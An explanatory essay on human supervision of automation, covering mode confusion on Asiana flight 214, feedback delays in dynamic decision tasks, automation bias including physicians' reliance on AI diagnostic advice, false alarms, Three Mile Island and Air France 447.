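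The captain did not know the current mode, and he also misunderstood how the automation worked. He told investigators that it did not matter whether he had selected flight level change, because the autothrottle was "always working". He also expected the 777 to protect him from low speed much as his previous aircraft, the Airbus A320, did. If he had read HOLD on the display, he might have questioned it, but by his own account he would still have expected the autothrottle to take over.

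The crew had a chance to recover 67 seconds before impact. The airline's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors, the displays that guide each pilot's steering, before a visual landing, then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), switching both off together would have returned the autothrottle to SPD, which would have maintained 137 knots even though the crew did not know they had lost speed control. The instructor switched off only the captain's flight director. The 777's manuals for pilots did not mention the effect of cycling the switches, according to *Operational Factors*, a presentation by NTSB investigators.

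The instructor noticed the low speed at about 200 feet and thought the autothrottle might not be working. It was working as designed, and Boeing had a sensible reason for the design. Roger Cox, another investigator, explained that on older models, pilots had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust thrust briefly. HOLD mode let them move the levers without disengaging it, but the autothrottle's low-speed protection was unavailable in that mode. Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* quotes Cox as saying that the protection, if available, would probably have increased thrust 20 seconds before impact and might have prevented the accident.

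Other pilots also misunderstood the system or did not know how it would behave. When investigators described a similar sequence to other Asiana instructors, one predicted that the autothrottle would stay in SPD, another did not know, and two gave the right answer. A contract instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots in simulators since 2006 learned only in 2012 that HOLD had no low-speed protection. In 2010 an FAA test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was alarmed when a Boeing 787, which used nearly the same logic, behaved the same way. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals but not to the 777's. Robert Sumwalt, a member of the safety board, cited this in a partial dissent, which Albright also reproduces, and argued that misunderstandings of the system were fairly common. These accounts come from a few people, and some were given after the crash, so they can't establish how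 common the misunderstandings were.

The surprise explains only part of the accident. The board's probable cause included the poorly managed descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing, and it thought fatigue had likely worsened the crew's performance. The airspeed was on the display throughout, but AeroSafety World quotes Bramble's estimate that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that it was low, and the captain at least 24. At 500 feet, the idling engines and steep descent already required the crew to abandon the landing, but they continued. Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, quotes the board's report that crews continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to landing.

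Still, the captain's belief about the autothrottle helps explain why he did not check the speed. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB therefore asked the FAA to require better 777 training and to review how the aircraft's automation controls airspeed.

### Searching for surprises in advance

Designers can look for such mismatches before anyone flies the aircraft. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby proposed describing both the system and the operator's mental model as state machines, which list the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. A program called a model checker then searches for sequences of events after which the two descriptions no longer match.

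The program starts both machines in matching states. It applies every possible event to both, records each pair of states they reach, and repeats this from every new pair until it finds no more. For each pair, it checks whether the two machines agree on a property the designers have chosen. If they don't, the program prints the events that led to that pair.

In an example simplified from the 777, the pilot's model has a single state in which the autothrottle controls the speed whenever it is switched on. The designers ask whether anything automatic is controlling the speed.

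| Event | The system | The pilot's model | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the autopilot on and the autothrottle in SPD | Yes, the autothrottle | Yes | Yes |
| Select flight level change | Yes, the autopilot | Yes | Yes |
| Disconnect the autopilot and pull the levers to idle | No | Yes | No |
| Switch both flight directors off | Yes, the autothrottle | Yes | Yes |

The search finds the mismatch after two actions. It also finds a way out, though designers might notice that a pilot would have no reason to think of it. The result depends on what the designers ask. If they had asked what was controlling the speed, the program would have reported a mismatch one step earlier, when the pilot thought the autothrottle was controlling it but the autopilot was. That mistake is harmless until the pilot disconnects the autopilot. If the designers ask about every detail, they may get a long list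 of differences that no pilot needs to know about.

An engineer could find this mismatch by hand, but a real system has too many combinations of modes to check that way. Ten components with five modes each have 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. A computer can search them all, including the unlikely ones.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that also examines the display. They checked whether an interface and its manual gave operators enough information to predict what the machine would do next. A display fails if two states look the same but respond differently to the same action. The 777's labels would pass in this small example because HOLD does not look like SPD, but the pilot's model still fails. Designers need to check both the display and operators' beliefs about it.

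It is hard to know what operators believe. Designers can base a mental model on training materials, but the Asiana captain's beliefs came partly from another aircraft, and his colleagues held different ones. Model checking also cannot show whether a busy pilot will read a visible label. It covers only what the designers have described, so a model in which the sensors always work would miss surprises that begin with false readings, as in the crashes of Air France flight 447 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

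Rushby demonstrated the method on the MD-88 airliner's autopilot. If a pilot adjusted the rate of climb at the wrong moment, the autopilot could cancel the planned level-off at the selected altitude and keep climbing. Researchers already knew about this problem from a simulator study, so the demonstration showed that the method could reproduce a known problem. It is weaker evidence that designers would find unknown problems, because they would first have to guess the relevant belief.

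### How often surprises happen in service

The FAA (1996) spent two years reviewing modern cockpits. Its basic conclusion, as the journalist David Learmount reported it, was that highly automated aircraft often surprised pilots and sometimes left them dangerously confused. The agency found no single solution.

Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots gives a rough idea of how often pilots are confused about the automation's mode. According to Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, they experienced an average of two mode confusions a year, most often with the automation that manages climbs and descents. Even at that low rate per pilot, an airline with thousands of pilots would have thousands of mode confusions a year. Accidents are far rarer, so in nearly all cases the crew must have recovered or the confusion must have been harmless.

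The true number could be higher, because pilots can report only the confusions they noticed and may forget minor ones. If the crew of flight 214 had happened to add thrust a little earlier, for example, they might have landed without ever learning that the autothrottle was in HOLD. The number could also be lower, because two pilots in the same cockpit may both count the same event.

Avi-Go also summarizes a 2013 FAA review in which automation-related surprise was a factor in 23% of the accidents examined and 45% of the incidents. Manual flying errors were a factor in 60% of the accidents. These categories can overlap, as they did at San Francisco, where the captain lost automatic speed control and then flew the approach badly by hand. Like Endsley's list of automation accidents, these percentages leave out uneventful flights, so they do not show how likely a surprise is on an ordinary flight.

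Sarter concluded in a 2024 review that researchers still could not describe in detail what good monitoring looks like, for one pilot or for a crew. Only five of the 20 eye-tracking studies in the review collected data specifically on how pilots monitor automation. Most of the 20 recorded one pilot at a time, although airliners have two, and few examined the order in which pilots looked at their instruments.

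## What delayed feedback does to control and learning

The Asiana crew could see their airspeed as it fell, but operators of many other systems see outdated readings or have to wait before a command has any visible effect. Brehmer (1989) pointed out in *Feedback Delays and Control in Complex Dynamic Systems* that the wait can last hours in some industrial processes. In most experiments, people who faced such delays overcorrected and often drew the wrong lesson from the results. A few experimenters found little or no lasting harm, and their results help show when delay matters.

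### Three delays that look the same

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, studied how people control simulated systems that keep changing while they decide. In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of feedback delay. An information delay is the time it takes the operator to learn that the process has changed. Dead time is the time between a decision and the start of the process's response, such as the time a slow command takes to arrive. A time constant is the time the process itself needs to respond.

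Suppose the water in a factory tank has dropped to 2.5 metres. At noon the operator sends a command to open the inlet valve wider, and at 12:01 the screen still shows 2.5 metres.

| Kind of delay | What has happened by 12:01 | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information delay: the screen is two minutes behind | The level is already rising | Estimate the present level from the old one, and judge the command only after 12:02 |
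| Dead time: the command takes two minutes to reach the valve | Nothing | Choose a command that will suit the tank at 12:02, and don't send it twice |
| Time constant: the tank is wide and fills slowly | Water is pouring in, but the level has barely moved | Allow for the water still to come, and for whatever the factory uses meanwhile |

The operator sees the same number in all three cases. Brehmer and Elg note that telling the delays apart requires more information about the task. At the tank, a time stamp on the reading would reveal an information delay, and a sensor on the valve would show whether the command had arrived.

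The difference between dead time and an information delay matters most before the operator has done anything. Dead time delays only the response to an action, so the screen is correct until the operator acts. An information delay makes the screen wrong whenever the level is changing, so the operator may not realise there is a reason to act. Many systems have all three delays at once, and the operator experiences only their sum.

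### How a late display misleads

A late display does the most damage when the quantity on it grows by multiplying. Suppose the queue of unanswered requests at a cloud computing service doubles every 10 seconds, and the operator's screen is 30 seconds behind. The queue doubles three times in 30 seconds, so it is already eight times as long as the screen shows. In general:

real value = displayed value × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

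If the service fails at 1,600 waiting requests, an operator who waits until the screen shows 200 will act just as it fails. To act when the real queue is 200, the operator would have to act when the screen shows 25, which may not look like a problem. If the command then takes another 20 seconds to take effect, the queue will by then have doubled five times instead of three, reaching 32 times the displayed length.

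Steady growth is easier to allow for than repeated doubling. If the queue grew by 10 requests a second and the screen ran 30 seconds late, the screen would always show 300 requests too few, and the operator could learn to add 300. When the queue keeps doubling, the error doubles with it, so adding a fixed number no longer works.

The delay also hides whether an intervention has worked. Suppose the operator acts when the screen shows 100 and the real queue is 800. Whether the action stops the growth at once or does nothing, the number on the screen will keep climbing from 100 to 800.

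| Seconds after the action | Screen | Real queue if the action worked | Real queue if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| 10 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 400 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 30 | 800 | 800 | 6,400 |

For 30 seconds the screen shows the same worsening numbers in both cases. An operator who has just solved the problem sees the queue grow eightfold and may well conclude that the action failed. Doing something stronger, or undoing the action, would then be a mistake based on accurate but outdated numbers.

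An operator who knows the delay can correct for it, because old readings give the right doubling time as long as the growth rate has not changed. Predictive displays do this calculation automatically. Without one, the operator has to do it under pressure, and the answer depends heavily on the doubling time. With a 30-second delay, a queue that doubles every 10 seconds is eight times its displayed length, but one that doubles every 15 seconds is only four times.

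### Moving and waiting

People can avoid reacting to old information by pausing until new information arrives. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan saw people do this in their 1960s studies of remote manipulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants moved objects with a mechanical hand while the experimenters delayed the feedback by up to a few seconds. Engineers expected such delays on the Moon because a radio signal takes more than two seconds to get there and back.

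The participants settled on a strategy Ferrell and Sheridan called move-and-wait. They made a movement without relying on feedback, stopped until they could see where the hand had ended up, and then made the next one. People who try to move continuously see the hand lagging and push further, then find it has gone too far. Waiting prevents this because each correction starts from a settled position.

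Waiting for each result before making the next movement slows the work. If a job takes ten movements and each result takes three seconds to appear, the operator waits thirty seconds in total. Ferrell and Sheridan could predict the time people needed from the number of movements and the length of the delay. To reduce the waiting, they later proposed supervisory control, in which a computer at the far end makes the small corrections so that the operator can send a goal and wait once.

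Move-and-wait also works only if the process doesn't change during the wait. A block on a table will be in the same place three seconds later, but the cloud service's queue, which doubles every ten seconds, will have grown by almost a quarter.

### Fighting a fire that keeps spreading

A forest fire also keeps spreading while people decide how to fight it. Brehmer and several colleagues studied this problem with NEWFIRE, a computer simulation in which the player is a fire chief. A fire starts in one square of an 18-by-18 map and spreads with the wind. The player sends out fire-fighting units, which need time to travel and more time to put the fire out. The right number of units depends on how big the fire will be when they arrive.

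In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder had ten students fight 28 fires each. Some fires started so near the base that one unit was enough, while others were far enough away to require four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones, so they did not closely match the number sent to the number needed. They also had trouble placing the units. They lost an average of 5.7 squares in the distant fires, although correct orders from the base would have kept the loss to four.

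The students had reduced the effect of the delay by moving nearly all their units out from the base before each fire started, so that some unit would be close wherever it broke out. In a second experiment, with 40 students, the experimenters prevented this. Performance fell, and the students no longer varied the number of units they sent according to how many a fire needed.

Brehmer and Elg then simplified the task. They told 46 students that every fire required either one unit or two, depending on whether it would spread before help arrived. The students practised on 60 fires with feedback and then faced 30 without it. For half of the students, 80% of the practice fires needed two units, while for the other half, 80% needed one.

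The mix of practice fires mattered a lot in the test, which it would not have done if the students had learned how long the units took. Those who had practised mostly on two-unit fires sent two units to 92% of the fires that needed them, but also to 49% of the fires that needed only one. In the other group, the figures were 73% and 16%.

Brehmer and Elg concluded that the students had mostly followed a "better safe than sorry" rule, since an extra unit wastes money but a missing one lets the fire escape. This explanation fits the first group better than the second, which sent too few units to 27% of the larger fires. Both groups could partly tell the two kinds of fire apart. The practice seems mainly to have changed how readily they sent a second unit when they were unsure.

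Sending too much help too early is a reasonable way to handle a delay if the extra help does no harm. The same habit can be dangerous in a control room, where adding too much water to a tank or cutting too much power from a grid creates a new problem.

### Forgetting the corrections already under way

Suppose the cloud service needs ten more servers, and each takes three minutes to start. The operator orders ten. A minute later the screen still shows a shortage of ten, so the operator orders ten more, and does the same a minute after that. When the first ten come online, twenty unnecessary servers are still starting. The operator mistakenly counted only the servers already running and not those on order.

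In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), John Sterman of MIT tested whether people make this mistake when all the information is in front of them. He had 49 people, including students, economists and company presidents, manage the machinery-making part of a simulated economy. In each of 36 rounds, they decided how much new machinery to order, which would arrive after a delay and add to their capacity. They had no time limit. The screen showed every quantity, including the orders that had not yet arrived, and players could call up a graph of all the earlier rounds.

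The only outside change was a rise in customers' orders from 450 units a round to 500. Allowing for machinery that wore out, players needed to raise capacity from 500 units to about 556. In one typical game, the player ordered heavily as unfilled orders piled up, and capacity eventually passed 1,600 units. The player then ordered nothing for years, let capacity fall too far and started a second cycle.

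Only four of the 49 players brought the system back into balance before the game ended. Sterman scored each game by the average gap between the capacity the player had and the capacity needed. The mean score was 591, or 31 times the best possible score of 19. Excluding one disastrous game, the mean was still 432, about 23 times the best possible score.

Sterman found that a simple rule reproduced the players' orders well:

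orders = replacements + a × (shortage of capacity) + b × (shortage of machinery on order)

The number *a*, the player's gain, measures how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and *b* measures how far the player accounts for orders already placed. If *b* is zero, the player orders the same machinery again and again until it arrives. In 27 of the 49 games, Sterman's estimate of *b* was zero or too small to distinguish from zero. Some of those players may have paid a little attention to outstanding orders, since each estimate rests on only 36 decisions. Across the games, scores were worse where *a* was high and better where *b* was high, as expected if players were overcorrecting because they forgot what was on the way.

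Besides coping with the delay, the players had to meet demand that grew with each order they placed, because machinery makers need machinery too. When Sterman simulated the rule with the players' average values of *a* and *b* but removed the effect of orders on demand, the system settled quickly without swinging.

Sterman's other 1989 study, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used the beer game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders from the next, and both orders and deliveries take weeks of game time. Customer demand doubles once, from four cases a week to eight, and then stays level. The players typically ran short, ordered far too much and ended up with a glut. Their costs were about ten times what a good ordering rule would have achieved. They, too, did not allow enough for beer they had ordered but not yet received. Afterwards, most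 of them guessed that customer demand had swung up and down, when their own orders had caused the swings.

People make the same misattribution over much shorter delays. In *Testing Dynamic Decision Making Under Real-Time Pressure*, Barlas and Dalkıran built a scuba-diving game in which players try to hover at ten metres by letting air into or out of a jacket. As a diver rises, the water pressure drops and the air in the jacket expands, which pushes the diver up faster. Players swung up and down in about 70% of the games. In 50 of 118 questionnaires, they answered that currents, wind or other hidden forces were definitely or possibly at work, although the simulation had none.

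Better displays may reduce these errors, but they don't remove the underlying difficulty. Sterman's players still made them with both numbers and graphs available. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers found in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* that people controlled a simulated inventory better with graphs than with tables, although the group with tables showed stronger evidence of learning.

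### Learning the wrong lesson

An operator can recover from a badly timed correction and learn from it, but delayed feedback also makes that learning harder, because the operator has to work out which of several past actions produced the current result.

Suppose an operator changes setting A on Monday, setting B on Tuesday and setting C on Wednesday, and the system runs better on Wednesday evening. If changes take two days to work, A caused the improvement. An operator who thinks they take one day will credit B, and one who expects immediate results will credit C. Each will then do more of whatever seemed to work.

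*Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman) describes how this happened in a manufacturing company. Managers who were short of output could press their workers to produce more, or spend time on maintenance and better methods. Pressure raised output almost at once, partly because workers skipped maintenance, which led to breakdowns later. Managers credited the pressure for the quick gain and came to believe that their workers were lazy and that improvement programmes did not work. The breakdowns then gave them a reason to apply more pressure.

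The three researchers used a simulation to test whether a more sophisticated way of learning would overcome the problems caused by delayed feedback. A simulated manager divides time among production, maintenance and process improvement, which affect output after different delays. The single best division never changes. They tried four ways of learning. One repeats whatever has worked, and another makes small random changes and keeps those that help. A third adjusts the division according to the correlation between each activity and output. The most sophisticated starts with the true form of the relationship between the activities and output, and only has to estimate its parameters.

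In the published version, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (2009), all four learners reliably found the best division if they judged the delays correctly. When they misjudged a delay, they learned much more slowly, and often either kept changing the division or settled on a worse one. The sophisticated learner had the same problem despite its better reasoning, because it was calculating from actions matched to the wrong results.

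This result comes from computer programs, so it shows that misjudging a delay is enough to spoil learning, but not that people misjudge it. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, ran two experiments in which people managed a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both ordinary participants and experienced managers toward strategies with quick returns, even when others would have done better. Delay and uncertainty also made people stick with the strategy they initially believed in. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs and did worse than the ordinary participants when the firm did not work the way they expected.

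*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* also reports an experiment with a simulated service firm. Random variation in results hurt learning only when delays were short. With long delays, people may learn so little from the results that the variation hardly matters.

When feedback is delayed, people supervising automation can easily conclude that a quick fix worked when it didn't. Restarting a program clears the symptoms within a minute, but the underlying fault may not cause them again for a week. By then several other things have changed, and the operator may blame one of them instead.

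### When delay did little harm

Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, varied the length of a delay and found no effect on performance. Participants set production at a simulated company and tried to keep its inventory steady while sales varied. Their production decisions also raised or lowered sales, either immediately or after a delay of two or four rounds. Each participant's score was the ratio of the lowest possible cost to their actual cost, so a perfect score was 1. Averaged over the conditions in which production affected sales, the scores were 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a two-round delay and 0.53 with a four-round delay. The strength of the effect on sales mattered more, and participants did worse as it increased in either direction.

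Only nine people completed the experiment, too few to rule out a modest effect of delay. The design also made the delay easy to handle. A change in production altered the inventory immediately, and only its side effect on sales came late. Diehl told the participants how strong that side effect would be and how late it would come.

Diehl returned to the question with Sterman in *Effects of feedback complexity on dynamic decision making* (1995). They again used an inventory task and varied both the delays and the strength of the side effects. This time people did worse as the delays grew longer. With long delays and strong side effects, many did worse than if they had made no corrections.

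The harm can also shrink with practice. In one part of Barlas and Dalkıran's study, groups of six to eight people played the same version of the diving game six times. The delays averaged only half a second of game time. On a measure of how far players strayed from ten metres, the average was 99 with no added delay, 169 when the air responded late and 199 when the depth reading was late. The difference between the two delayed versions was not statistically significant. The gap between players with and without delays narrowed over the six games. Barlas and Dalkıran also describe a 1995 paper by Brehmer in which people who received late information eventually did as well as people who received it on time.

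Knowing about the delay cannot by itself explain what protected Diehl's participants, because Barlas and Dalkıran also told their players about the delays and their length. The location of the delay is a more likely explanation. In Diehl's experiment it held up a side effect, but in the diving game it came between the players' main action and its visible result. Strong feedback worsened performance in both experiments and in Sterman's machinery game. Late results do little damage when corrections are small and the system tolerates errors, but much more when people make large corrections and the system amplifies them.

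People may also cope better with a delay they can see. Brehmer and Nählinder report that players in earlier fire-fighting experiments quickly found a way to cope with slow-moving units but had considerable trouble when commands or reports were late. Players could see the units moving slowly, but they had to infer that a report was old. The diving game can't settle this because players could see neither of its delays.

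Practice helps most when feedback comes soon enough for people to connect it with what they did. In Sterman's example, people who are new to alcohol often drink too much because they don't feel the last drink yet, but most learn because the consequences arrive within hours. A manager, by contrast, may see only one or two business cycles in a career, which leaves few chances to learn from them.

People may also be unable to apply what they learned when the system changes. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) had 122 students launch a new product in five simulated markets that differed in how strongly sales led to more sales. Average results improved from one market to the next. But strong feedback lowered the students' results as much at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that they had learned what numbers to expect but not how the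 market worked.

An operator who has practised for years with a two-second delay may have learned to allow only for a delay of that length. If a network fault stretches it to twenty seconds, the operator will respond too soon and repeat the response too often.

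## How operators judge conflicting signals and alarms

Up-to-date readings can still disagree. An alarm may sound while the gauge beside it looks normal, or two airspeed indicators in the same cockpit may show different speeds. The operator then has to decide which signal to trust and whether several signals have the same cause, and often has to choose what to do first without knowing what is wrong.

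### Combining evidence that disagrees

Suppose an alarm at the factory tank warns that the water is about to overflow, while a separate gauge shows a normal three metres. Before the alarm, the odds of an overflow were 1 to 99, a chance of 1%. The alarm is 20 times as likely to sound when the tank is about to overflow as when it isn't. The gauge is five times as likely to read normal when the tank is fine as when it is about to overflow. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the operator multiplies the odds by 20 for the alarm and divides them by 5 for the gauge:

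(1/99) × 20 ÷ 5 = 4/99

Odds of 4 to 99 mean the chance of an overflow is about 4%. The alarm alone would have raised it to 17%. The operator should therefore believe the gauge, but it may still be worth walking over to the tank. If the walk takes a minute and an overflow would stop the factory for eight hours, a 4% chance of an overflow means losing about 19 minutes of production on average.

The multiplication works only if each signal adds something new. A second and a third alarm, each as informative on its own as the first, add nothing if all three take their reading from the same float, because a float that sticks too high will set them all off.

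| What the operator sees | Chance of an overflow if the alarms are independent | Chance if they share one float |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, normal gauge | 4% | 4% |
| Two alarms, normal gauge | 45% | 4% |
| Three alarms, normal gauge | 94% | 4% |

Counting signals without knowing which sensors they come from can also falsely reassure operators. If two screens show a normal level but both take it from one gauge, an operator who treats them as independent readings will put the chance of an overflow at 0.8% instead of 4%.

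Operators rarely know these numbers, and nobody does the calculation while an alarm is ringing. They also have to consider urgency. A 4% chance of an overflow within two minutes may need attention before a pump that has certainly failed but will do no damage until tomorrow.

### Following the computer against the instruments

People supervising automation often don't weigh conflicting signals at all. Researchers use the term automation bias for two kinds of error: following automated advice without checking it against other information, and missing a problem because the automation did not report it.

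*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

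Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Students with the aid still did slightly better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much worse the errors it causes are than the ones it prevents.

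On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so exaggerated faith in it does not explain their errors. They may have looked at the gauges and discounted them, or not looked at all. To find out, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. When told how reliable each source was, these students usually chose the more reliable one and showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator had not checked the gauges, although a choice on paper involves none of the workload of flying.

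Professionals also act on false alarms. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone did not justify a shutdown.

Experience seems to help people resist wrong automated suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

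In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians who were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, while those given only sound recommendations scored 84.9%. The gap was probably larger on the three flawed cases, because the averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice.

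General reminders to check do little. In another of Skitka's experiments, students made no fewer errors when they were told they must verify the aid's directives, when the screen displayed the word "Verify", or when they worked with a second crew member. Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but not the number of events they missed. Warnings that indicate which recommendations most need checking may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians, half of whom saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation based on the judgement of three other AI models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

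### The indicator light at Three Mile Island

Checking another instrument helps only if that instrument measures the right thing. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically. A relief valve had correctly opened to reduce pressure, but it did not close again, and cooling water escaped through it.

At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room indicated that a valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in its 1979 *Report Of The President's Commission* that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Once the system had sent that signal, the light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open. It therefore gave no evidence about whether the valve was stuck, and the operators should not have changed their minds because of it. The plant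 had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light could not detect a repeat of that failure.

Other instruments pointed to a leak. BTW Media lists a hot drain pipe, falling coolant pressure, rising radiation in the containment building and a sump that was filling with water. But the drain pipe had been hot for weeks because of a small leak, so the operators could attribute its temperature to that. They also saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates the reactor's pressure, so they concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency water supply.

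The level was misleading because the water in the reactor had started to boil, and steam was pushing water up into the pressurizer. The commission found that the operators had no specific training in the dangers of this condition. The operators did not stop the leak until about two hours and twenty-two minutes after it began. The commission criticized their decisions, training and equipment, and concluded that their errors had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

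### Holding on to a first diagnosis

The operators kept believing that the reactor had too much water despite a good deal of evidence against it. Researchers call this fixation. It can be hard to tell from good judgement at the time, because one odd reading is not enough reason to abandon a well-founded diagnosis. The danger is that people explain away each odd reading separately. An old leak could explain a hot pipe, and water from somewhere else could explain a full sump, but a stuck valve would explain both.

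People may also fill in missing evidence with what they expected. In a flight simulator experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a test in which physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, answered again after seeing an AI model's diagnosis, and answered a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's response was misleading, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not undo the effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 7 to almost 7,000, so the estimate is extremely imprecise. An unchanged answer also doesn't necessarily indicate fixation, since the physician may have had no better idea.

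### False alarms and the people who ignore them

Operators often have good reason to distrust a warning. In the tank example, five out of six alarms would be false even though the alarm is quite informative, because overflows are so rare. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set the threshold very low deliberately, to avoid missing anything dangerous, which makes false alarms even more common.

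*A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) cites an estimate that, for aircraft en route, 62% of alerts about conflicting flight paths and 91% of alerts about low altitude required no action from the controller. Operators who hear too many such alerts may respond slowly or switch them off, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

False alarms and missed events can affect behaviour differently. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when it is silent. Early experiments suggested that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, but Ruskin and colleagues cite later ones in which each kind of error reduced both. They also describe experiments in which errors by one aid quickly made people lose trust in as many as seven others that worked perfectly. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026),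 in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that researchers still don't know whether false alarms and misses differ in their effects because one is easier to notice or because they affect trust differently.

Ignoring an alarm that is often false can be sensible, although it does harm when an alert is true. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less and did better at the flying task.

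Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic for themselves and did not have to rely on the alert alone, whereas many participants in laboratory studies have little else to go on.

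*Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers filmed 551 hours of care at a children's hospital and recorded 11,745 monitor alarms, of which only 50 required action. The nurses' median response time was 10.4 minutes. But in research that the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia summarizes, nurses responded to the alarms that mattered in less than a minute on average. A slow overall response time may mean that people have stopped listening, or that they are good at telling which alarms to ignore.

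In a 2026 driving study, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings once the experimenters added false alarms, whether the warnings were mostly right or mostly wrong. Earlier driving studies had given mixed results. The cry-wolf effect is real, but it seems to depend on whether people have another way to check. A high rate of false alarms does not prove that operators will miss a true one.

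### The stall warning on Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against a stall (a loss of much of the wings' lift).

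The captain of Air France Flight 447 was on a rest break when one of the two copilots raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that the pilots never mentioned the warning, and that the cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. They might have recognized the stall from that number.

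According to AeroSafety World, the pilots may have taken the stall warning for a false alarm, or thought that the shaking of the aircraft meant it was flying too fast. After losing their airspeed readings, they had reason to doubt their instruments. But the stall warning depended mainly on small vanes that measure the angle of attack, so a blocked speed probe was not a good reason to dismiss it.

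The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When a pilot lowered the nose, which is how one recovers from a stall, the measured speed rose, the computers accepted the readings again and the warning came back, and raising the nose could silence it.

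Designers have a reason to reject sensor readings when the air is moving too slowly to position the sensors properly. But the stall warning could then be silent either because the aircraft was flying normally or because it was so deep in a stall that the system had rejected the readings. A pilot who judged each control movement by its effect on the warning would have learned to do the wrong thing. The pilots did not discuss the warning, so nobody can know whether they reasoned this way.

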